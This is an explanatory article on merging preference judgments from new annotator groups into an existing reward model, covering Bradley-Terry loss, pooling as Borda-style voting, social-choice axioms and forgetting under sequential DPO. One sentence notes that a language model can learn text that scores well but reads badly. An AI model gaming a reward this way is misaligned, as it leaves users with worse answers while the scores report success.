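# Adding new annotator populations to an existing reward model: methods, forgetting, fairness and whose judgments count

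## What is a reward model, and what changes when new people judge for it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers of large language models train it on people's comparisons of responses, so that the ones people prefer score higher, and then use the scores to adjust a language model or to choose among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model's scores replace the human judges, so the people who compared the responses have an influence on later answers that nobody else has. For example, about 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, OpenAI's precursor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as matching the preferences of "a specific group of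 people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Suppose the developer later wants the scores to reflect other people as well, perhaps speakers of another language or specialists in some trade. The developer then has the existing reward model and a new batch of comparisons from these people. The annotators behind the existing model are the incumbents, and those who made the new comparisons are the newcomers. Several methods can combine the old model with the new judgments, and they differ most in what happens when the two groups disagree.

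### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair is one prompt, two responses to it and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Annotators can produce several pairs at once by ranking more than two responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into all the pairs it contains. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

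A reward model usually has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large language model that turns text into a long list of numbers, called features. The head is a small final layer that turns the features into one score. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that already followed instructions. They removed its last layer, which produces the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Some newer reward models write a critique, but Wu's (2025) survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars*, still lists the single number as the most common format.

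Training rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which also serves to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y^+$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ for the other one. The formula gives the probability of that preference as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

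and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and a pair scored in the wrong order by 2 points pushes on the scores about seven times as hard as a pair in the right order by the same margin. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point, which they did by shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

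Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. It assumes that every response has one true score, and that each annotator, drawn at random from a population, adds a personal bias to that score and picks the response that then comes out higher. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results. Disagreement is then random variation around a shared truth. That may be a tolerable simplification for 40 contractors who passed the same screening test. It is a much worse one when a second population arrives whose biases all lean the same way, because the loss has no term for who gave a label and treats pairs from newcomers and incumbents identically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labels more cautiously, as judgments made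 under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may differ.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three main uses for the scores. A developer can keep only the highest-scoring responses as examples for further training. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because a language model can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. The simplest use, best-of-N selection, leaves the language model unchanged. It writes several answers to a question, for example 16, and the user sees the one with the top score. Only the order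 of the scores matters here, so ranking two answers near the top in the wrong order can change which one the user sees.

### New people, new domains, or both

Talk of "new preference data" tends to run together situations that need separate treatment.

New people may judge the same kinds of prompt as before. For example, a company whose American contractors have compared recipes, condolence notes and travel tips might ask people in India and Brazil to compare answers to similar requests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, illustrate how preferences might differ with a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One group prefers a reply that affirms their faith, while another prefers a secular one. Large datasets of this kind now exist. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five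 countries, and *PLURAL* (2026) offers about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

The mildest case is a change of individuals within one pool, which Ouyang and colleagues tested directly. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on judgments from four and tested them on the fifth. The models matched the unseen group's preferences on 69.6% of pairs, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose judgments they were trained on. This drop is small, particularly since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the fifth group was hired in the same way and given the same instructions as the other four, so the result gives little guidance on how well a reward model would predict the judgments of a new population.

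The same kind of annotators may also judge a new domain. For example, contractors who compared recipes and travel tips might move on to comparing spreadsheet formulas. Their tastes have not changed and no old pair has received a conflicting label, so if the reward model becomes less accurate on recipes, conflicting tastes are unlikely to be the reason.

The judges and the questions can also change together, as when nurses begin to compare answers about medication for a reward model trained on the public's judgments of answers to everyday questions. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example. Its general data are 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. One of its target sets contains mathematics, science and coding pairs labelled by qualified annotators or by automatic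 checks of correctness. The study uses the target set to decide how much each general comparison should count. It doesn't add new judges to a finished model, but a developer who did so would face the same kind of gap between data sets. If the labels in such a target set follow a different pattern, the cause could be the judges or the questions. To find out which, someone would have to give the old questions to the new judges, or the new questions to the old ones.

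### Forgetting and overruling

After the update, the developer may find that the reward model agrees with the incumbents on fewer of the pairs they judged that were held out of training. This could be due to forgetting or overruling. *Forgetting* is a loss of accuracy on incumbents' judgments that the newcomers don't dispute. For example, the model may no longer score a recipe with the right oven temperature above one with the wrong temperature, even though everybody still wants the right one. *Overruling* is a loss of accuracy on incumbents' judgments because the newcomers disagree and the model now orders the responses their way. For example, the incumbents liked a curt answer, the newcomers like a gentle one, and the model now scores the gentle one higher.

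A drop in accuracy on the old data can come from forgetting or from overruling, where the model sides with the newcomers against the incumbents. Suppose the old model orders 720 of 1,000 held-out incumbent pairs as the incumbents did, and the updated model orders 660 that way. Suppose also that the newcomers would pick the opposite response in 90 of the 1,000. The whole drop is overruling if the 60 lost pairs all lie among those 90, and forgetting if they all lie among the other 910. Accuracy is 66% in both cases, so it can't tell the developer which occurred. The net loss can also understate the damage, since a model that gets 100 pairs newly wrong and 40 newly right also shows a loss of 60.

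The difference between forgetting and overruling matters because the obvious remedy for a drop is to mix old pairs back into the training data. If the drop comes from forgetting, this restores something everyone wanted. If it comes from overruling, the remedy moves the model back towards the incumbents on the questions where the two groups disagree. That is a decision about whose judgment should prevail, even if the developer thinks of it as maintenance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly warns that performance drops in language models after further training have two distinct causes, and that confusing them leads to the wrong fix. Its second cause is the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when a model is made better behaved. This differs from overruling, but the same reasoning applies.

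That guide's description of forgetting as the destruction of knowledge, irreversible without retraining, is too strong. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored lost abilities. Accuracy measured at a single moment therefore doesn't even show whether forgotten knowledge is lost or just inaccessible.

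To tell forgetting from overruling, a developer needs pairs that both groups have judged. The developer can then sort the incumbents' held-out pairs by whether the newcomers agree, and measure accuracy on each set before and after the update. The best-known data set that allows this is MultiPref. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each of its 10,461 pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and their labels differed in some way, including ties, on 23.6%. Jha calls the 9.2% a lower bound because unanimous pairs are probably easier, but that seems a little too confident, since the rate over the full data set ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%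 depending on how one breaks ties. The two experts on a pair also disagreed with each other half the time, so two newcomers per pair are too few to establish what the newcomers as a group think about it.

Few other data sets are suitable. Jha tried two more but could not use them, because PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same pair, and HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators. Community Alignment includes more than 2,500 sets of responses, each judged by at least ten people, which helps when those people include members of both groups.

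When old and new data share no prompts, their labels cannot contradict each other, but accuracy on the old data can still fall, and that drop is not necessarily forgetting. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a language model directly on preferences for harmless answers and then on preferences for helpful ones. Its accuracy on the harmlessness preferences fell from 67.0% to 61.4%, although fewer than 1% of prompts overlapped and no pair had its label reversed. A reward model that learns to favor gentle answers from nurses' judgments on medication questions can also start to favor them for recipes. Whether that counts as forgetting or as overruling the earlier annotators depends on what the nurses would have said about the recipes, and usually nobody has asked them.

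### An example with two groups and two weights

A small numerical case makes the conflict easier to follow. Suppose a fixed backbone reduces each response to two features, how blunt it is and how far it uses local examples (the name of the local regulator, say, rather than "the relevant authority"). The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

$$r = t_1 \cdot \text{bluntness} + t_2 \cdot \text{local examples}.$$

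In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse reward models whose output is a weighted sum of features from a fixed backbone.

The incumbents like blunt answers. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{inc}} = \tfrac12 (t_1 - 1)^2,$$

and $t_2$ is missing from it because their comparisons never varied in local examples. Both responses in every pair had equally many, so the second feature cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Zhu and colleagues work through a miniature of the same situation, in which two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), the first weight drops out, and the data fit equally well whatever its value. Such gaps are common in practice. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models, on average only 15% of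 the sets contained even one response that leaned towards traditional values, and annotators cannot reveal a preference for something that no one shows them. What a reward model learns depends on which comparisons go into it, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) observes.

The newcomers dislike bluntness and like local examples, and their pairs varied in both:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12 (t_1 + 1)^2 + \tfrac12 (t_2 - 1)^2.$$

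These curves approximate the Bradley-Terry loss near its minimum, where any smooth loss is roughly a parabola. For simplicity, the parabolas all have a minimum loss of 0 and are equally steep. The approximation requires some disagreement within each group. If every incumbent chose the blunter response in every pair, the true loss would keep falling as $t_1$ grew and would have no minimum.

The old reward model has weights $(t_1, t_2) = (1, 0)$. The incumbents' data moved $t_1$ to 1 and left $t_2$ at its starting value of 0. At these weights the incumbents' loss is 0 and the newcomers' is 2.5, of which 2 comes from bluntness and 0.5 from local examples. If the developer continues training on the newcomers' pairs alone, the weights end at $(-1, 1)$, with a loss of 2 for the incumbents and 0 for the newcomers. When a user asks how to dispute a phone bill, one possible reply is blunt and generic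 (features 1 and 0), and another is gentle and names the local regulator (features 0 and 1). Under the old weights the blunt reply scores 1 and the gentle one 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the blunt reply a 73% chance of being preferred. Under the new weights the scores are −1 and 1, and that chance falls to 12%.

All of the incumbents' loss of 2 is overruling, because it comes from the change in $t_1$, on which the groups want opposite things. The change in $t_2$ did not hurt them. To include forgetting, the example would need a third weight, perhaps for correct arithmetic, that both groups want high and the newcomers' pairs never test. Training on the newcomers' pairs would leave that weight unchanged in this toy model, but in a real network the same backbone weights serve many traits, so a step that lowers the scores of blunt answers can also disturb how the model scores arithmetic.

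The two extremes are (1, 0), which gives the newcomers' judgments no weight, and (−1, 1), which gives the incumbents' judgments none. Every method for adding the newcomers' judgments, from pooling all the data to merging separately trained models, produces a point other than these two. Any method that produces a single value of $t_1$ applies an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists aggregation as a separate step before reward model training. But when each pair has only one annotator, there is nothing to aggregate at that step, and the preferences are combined during training.

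## Does training on the pooled data already decide whose judgments win?

The simplest way to add the newcomers is to put their preference pairs together with the incumbents' and train the reward model again on everything. The developer throws no old data away, so pooling can look like the neutral choice. It is an aggregation rule like any other, and in the two-group example the rule fits on one line. If the newcomers supply a share $s$ of the pairs, training minimizes

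$$(1-s)\,L_{\text{inc}} + s\,L_{\text{new}},$$

and for any $s$ above zero the minimum lies at $t_1 = 1-2s$ and $t_2 = 1$. The incumbents' loss there is $2s^2$ and the newcomers' is $2(1-s)^2$. The last column of the table gives the chance, according to the Bradley-Terry formula, that a person prefers the blunt, generic reply about the phone bill to the gentle, local one.

| Newcomers' share of pairs | Weights $(t_1, t_2)$ | Incumbents' loss | Newcomers' loss | Blunt reply preferred |
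|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (old model) | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 10% | (0.8, 1) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 45% |
| 25% | (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 1.125 | 38% |
| 50% | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 100% | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 12% |

The weight on local examples reaches the value the newcomers want even when they supply only 10% of the pairs, because the incumbents' pairs don't pull it the other way. This is enough to put the gentle reply ahead, by 1 point to 0.8. A real training run stops before it reaches the exact minimum, so a small share would move $t_2$ less far. The groups disagree about bluntness, so its weight depends entirely on each group's share of the pairs.

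### Labels as votes

On the disputed feature, then, each label acts as a vote. With 9,000 old pairs and 1,000 new ones, the bluntness weight settles at 0.8. To bring it to 0, the developer could buy 8,000 more labels from the new annotators, discard 8,000 of the old pairs, or count each new pair nine times in the loss. All three give the same minimum. If nobody sets the balance deliberately, the annotation budget determines it by default. Replay, which mixes only some of the old pairs into training on the new ones, is partial pooling and follows the same arithmetic.

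Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) make the same observation about mixed preference datasets in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*. Training on a mixture implicitly weights each dataset by its share of the pairs, so the model tends to drift towards the largest one. They add that difficulty also matters, because harder pairs usually produce larger gradients and so change the model more. New annotators who contradict the old model may therefore have somewhat more influence per label than existing annotators who confirm it, at least early in training. This is only indirect evidence about new populations, because the datasets in their experiments differ in task and objective (summaries, answers from web searches, helpfulness, harmlessness).

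Each label counts as one vote, and people contribute very different numbers of labels. One newcomer who labels 1,000 pairs counts for as much as 100 incumbents who label ten each. A label also doesn't record how much the choice mattered to the person who made it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the grant to pay for college.

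The 50:50 row of the table shows a related problem. The two groups have opposing preferences about bluntness, but the pooled model gives it a weight of 0, as it would if nobody cared. This is a limit of the data as well as of the method. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart, if the developer records which labels came from the same person.

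### Bradley-Terry training ranks by Borda score

Real labels record only which response won, and a reward model trained on them ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in eighteenth-century France. This differs from the simple averaging suggested by the parabolas in the two-group example. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the third. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers a candidate to a randomly chosen rival.

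Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on the judgments of a mixed population ranks responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let $z$ be a response drawn from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

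The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for $y$, and the right side is the actual one, the Borda score. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The proof does not require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it holds for two groups with opposite tastes.

The theorem does need three other conditions. First, training must be able to change each response's score without changing the others. Second, there must be enough comparisons to determine the population's preference on every pair. Third, the pairs must come from the same known distribution no matter who judges them; Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely. A real reward model breaks the first condition, and adding new annotators often breaks the third, since they tend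 to judge different prompts or responses from the existing ones. The theorem is best read as describing the scores that minimize the loss when the network is flexible enough to produce them.

A small case shows how this differs from majority rule. Sixty incumbents rank three replies a, b, c. The newcomers all rank them b, c, a, and everyone compares all three pairs. A reply gets one point for each comparison it wins, so with $n$ newcomers, a has 120 points, b has $60+2n$ and c has $n$. The 31st newcomer puts b ahead of a, 122 points to 120. But 60 of the 91 people, about two thirds, still prefer a to both b and c. Solving the equation above for this case gives scores of about 1.60 for b, 1.57 for a and 0 for c. The model therefore predicts that 51% of people prefer b to a, when only 34% do. Under best-of-N selection, users who used to see a now see b.

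The reason is c, a reply that nobody ranks first. The newcomers place a below both of the others, while the incumbents place b only one step below a, so comparisons with c help b and hurt a. If c makes up a share $w$ of the responses drawn for comparison, b leads once the newcomers exceed $(1-w)/2$ of the annotators. With three equally common replies, that threshold is one third. If the developer never samples c, it is one half, and b takes the lead only when the 61st newcomer joins. If the language model happens to write c in two wordings, so that half of the sampled replies are versions of c, the threshold drops to one quarter and 21 newcomers are enough, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed.

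Near-duplicates of this kind are common because a language model often words the same few answers in many ways, so the choice of candidate responses affects how annotators' judgments are combined. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight in the loss when many others are similar to it. This keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added, but only under a chosen measure of similarity, so somebody must still decide when two answers count as close.

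Promoting b may not be a mistake. Everyone ranks b first or second, while a third of the people rank a last, and Borda's method generally favors such compromises over responses that divide people. Critics object that it rewards blandness. For a developer who wants a minority's judgments to count, the method has an advantage over majority rule, under which the first 59 newcomers would have no effect on which reply comes first. It is harder to defend making the newcomers' influence depend on how often the sampler happened to produce c.

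A routine data-cleaning step can remove that influence altogether. When several people judge the same pair, developers often replace their votes with a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the case above, a wins two contests and b wins one, so a stays first until the newcomers match the incumbents in number. A majority label meant to reduce noise can therefore override up to 59 people.

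Borda's method also rewards tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward learning inherits this weakness. If the 60 incumbents falsely reported the order a, c, b, then b would have only 62 points after 31 newcomers joined, and a would stay first. Paid annotators seldom know enough about the other labels to try this, but an organized group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

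### When two electorates agree

Voting theorists have also studied what should happen when an electorate grows, and two of their axioms apply directly to a developer who adds annotators. The first is *reinforcement*, which Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, define for two groups of voters with no members in common. If any candidates would win in both groups separately, exactly those candidates should win when the groups vote together. So if the incumbents' data and the newcomers' data would each put reply a on top, a model trained on both should surely do the same.

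Borda's method satisfies reinforcement because a candidate's total is the sum of its points from each group. Pooled Bradley-Terry training also satisfies it under the theorem's conditions, which include that both groups judge pairs drawn in the same way. Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat all voters alike, treat all candidates alike and let an overwhelmingly large group prevail, only those that award points by rank satisfy reinforcement.

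Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that no rule can satisfy reinforcement and also elect the candidate who beats every rival by a majority whenever there is one. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with nine voters, treated here as six incumbents and three newcomers. Two incumbents rank the replies a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Majorities of four to two prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so no reply beats both of the others. The rule must still pick at least one reply. We can assume it picks a, because the same argument works for b or c with the names swapped. Two newcomers rank the replies a, c, b and one ranks them c, a, b. Majorities of the newcomers prefer a to each of the others, so a rule that follows majorities picks a here as well. But when all nine vote together, c beats both a and b by five to four. The rule must now pick c, although it picked a for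 each group separately. Borda's method still picks a, with 11 points to 10 for c and 6 for b.

Brandt and colleagues found by computer search that the conflict can arise with eight voters but not with seven, so it doesn't require a large or strange electorate. Pooled training favors reinforcement. A developer who trained one reward model per group and combined their outputs by vote would be making another choice, possibly without noticing.

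Losing reinforcement looks fairly harmless in the nine-voter case. The newcomers favor a as a group, but one of them ranks c first, and that vote tips a very close contest. The second axiom, *positive involvement*, requires less. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) define it in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle* to mean that a winning candidate must still win after one more voter joins who ranks that candidate first. It would be hard to justify a method that violated this axiom, since newcomers would make their favorite lose by taking part.

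Split Cycle, a rule that Ding and colleagues study, satisfies both positive involvement and majority rule by ignoring the narrowest majorities in each circle. For the six incumbents, it declares a three-way tie. Adding the two newcomers who rank a first keeps a among the winners, and a loses only when the third, who prefers c, is added. Ding and colleagues also note that reinforcement has a weaker version for whole rankings. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, satisfies that version. This is somewhat reassuring because a reward model produces a ranking, but less so with best-of-N selection, where users see only the winner.

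### Unanimous preferences that the model reverses

The discussion of Borda so far assumed a separate score for every response. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that sharing weights can break even more basic guarantees. The paper tests two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the model scores the preferred response higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward model can produce that ranking, it does.

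With free scores, Bradley-Terry training satisfies the first axiom and fails the second. In the case of 60 incumbents and 31 newcomers, everyone prefers b to c and the model ranks b above c, but the majorities favor the order a, b, c and the model returns b, a, c. Ge and colleagues prove that training can fail both axioms when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the two-group example. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses, and it holds even if every annotator has compared every pair. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026) found an incorrect value in the proof but say that correcting it establishes the result.

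*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example of such a failure with only four responses. A version with round numbers uses two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of the annotators are incumbents, who care only about detail, and the rest are newcomers, who care only about warmth.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Incumbents' rank | Newcomers' rank | Score after pooled training |
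|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | 4 | −6 | 1 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Long | 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Improved plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | −0.003 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The improved plain reply is slightly warmer and more detailed than the plain one, and all the annotators prefer it, but the pooled model scores it lower. After training, the model's weights are about −0.07 on detail and −0.19 on warmth, so it penalizes both qualities even though no annotator dislikes either.

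This happens because the labels record how many annotators prefer each reply, not how far apart the replies are. Two thirds of the annotators prefer the longest reply to the long one, a difference of 1 unit of detail, and the same two thirds prefer the long reply to the plain one, a difference of 3 units. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the score gaps to be much more alike than the gaps in detail, and the only weights that come close raise the score of colder replies. That distorts the comparison between the two plain replies, but their features differ so little that the error adds almost nothing to the loss.

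The Borda result and this failure are compatible because the model has too few weights to score all four replies freely. With only the longest, long and plain replies, two weights are enough to set the two score gaps freely, and the model respects every unanimous preference. The weights determined by those three replies then fix the fourth reply's score. Halpern and colleagues observe that the restriction that lets a reward model score unseen responses can also break the guarantees of the underlying voting rule.

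In this example, a model trained for long enough on the incumbents' pairs alone would order all four replies as the incumbents do. After the newcomers' pairs are added, it gets the two plain replies in the wrong order, although both groups agree about them. This is forgetting rather than overruling, and it happens even though every old pair is still in the training data. Hollender and Kraiczy explain it by a limit on how large the weights can usefully grow. When annotators agree, training can scale up the weights until even small differences between responses come out right. Disagreement prevents this, because a large score gap on a disputed pair raises the loss whichever response it favors. Training then uses the limited weights to fit the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are those between very different responses or along common directions.

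Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both fail even with a more flexible reward model, such as a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded weights. These constructions are worst cases that use more responses as the model grows, and they do not show how often a large reward model would reverse a unanimous preference in practice. The paper also shows that, under further assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point equally in all directions, though it can still fail majority consistency. Real preference data do not meet this condition, but the result suggests checking how the responses in the new annotators' pairs differ in their features, as well as how many pairs there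 are.

The other approach is to change the training objective. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that ranks responses from the top down. For each position, it considers only the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The rule satisfies both axioms, but the developer must know, at least approximately, which response in each pair the majority prefers and which preferences are unanimous. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain this information. The rule also assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each annotator's ranking.

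Nasipuri and colleagues drop that last assumption. They add a correction, called slack, to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total slack with which the model satisfies all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as the circles allow. This total measures how far the annotators' preferences lie from anything a linear reward can express. Slack does not help with responses that were not in the data, so a second version of the method also penalizes the mistakes the linear part makes without slack, and the developer uses only that part.

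They tested it on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements on which people with different opinions might agree. For each of 500 sampled questions, five people had ranked four statements. A linear reward trained with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively. The Bradley-Terry results matter more for pooling, because they show that training on real people's rankings can reverse unanimous preferences, though not often. The improvement is harder to interpret, because the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they had used for fitting. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a good fit may not carry over to new statements. Most of the gain is also in majority preferences, which Bradley-Terry training isn't designed to follow. A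 developer who adopts the method to repair a flaw in pooling would also move from Borda's rule towards majority rule, under which a small group of newcomers has less influence.

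## How much is forgotten when training continues on new judgments, and what do replay and penalties save?

With pooling, the developer has to retrain the reward model on every pair from every group each time a new group arrives. Starting from the existing weights and training only on the newcomers' pairs takes less compute, but in the two-group example it leads to (−1, 1), where the incumbents have no influence left. The effect is milder in experiments with real networks, where accuracy on the earlier preferences ranges from about eleven points lower to almost three points higher.

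### What later training does to earlier preferences

The widest range of results comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, on two objectives in succession. They did this for four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model itself on preference pairs. The resulting model contains an implicit reward,

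$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Accuracy here means the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, with the original Llama as the reference. A model that had not changed at all would score 50%.

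| Data | Objective | Accuracy when trained alone | Trained first, then the other | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
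| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Five of the eight objectives lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points when training moved on to the other objective. The last column suggests that most of this drop comes from fitting two objectives into one model rather than from forgetting. Helpfulness on HH-RLHF reaches 66% when trained alone and stays below 58% once harmlessness is also in the training, whichever comes first. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF and coherence show the same pattern. Order changes an objective's final accuracy by at most 3.8 points, and differences of two or three points could be chance, since there was one training run per order and 1,000 test pairs or fewer. Putting the old pairs back into training would therefore probably recover less than the full drop. A run on both objectives at once would settle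 this, but the study does not include one.

The objectives also differ in how firmly the first round of training establishes them. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, stayed at about 96%. After the first stage, the preferred answer led by 14.1 points of implicit reward on average, compared with 0.9 for harmlessness on HH-RLHF. A lead that large is hard to erase, so the result is better evidence that those pairs are easy than that preferences for harmless answers are durable in general.

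Scoring the new pairs with the old model before training on them predicted whether the objectives would hurt each other on two of three datasets. On UltraFeedback, a model trained only to follow instructions already scored 84.3% on honesty, and neither objective later hurt the other. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training pushed helpfulness down to 38.1%, below the 50% of an unchanged model, and training in either order caused losses. The prediction failed on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness training alone raised harmlessness to 73.5%, but harmlessness training still lowered helpfulness by ten points. In that run, the average lead of the more helpful answers over the less helpful ones doubled from 0.62 to 1.23 while accuracy fell, which can happen when a few pairs gain a lot and many lose a little. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen an improvement.

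For this reason Bhandari and colleagues also followed individual pairs. Before and after the second stage, they measured the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token, so that long responses would not dominate. When helpfulness followed harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the lead grew on 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs, even though accuracy fell. In the opposite order, it grew on only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. When they sorted these helpfulness pairs by their lead after the first stage, the quarter with the largest leads had lost the most and the quarter with the smallest had lost nothing. Some of that is a statistical artefact, because top-ranked pairs owe part of their lead to chance and tend to fall back after any further training. But on UltraFeedback the top quarter gained the most, which this artefact can't explain.

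The study tests objectives in a language model's implicit reward, not new populations or a separate reward model. It covers one language model and trains only adapters, small added matrices that amount to about 1% of the weights. It also found that the gradients for the objectives were nearly perpendicular, which is relevant to methods that alter the training step.

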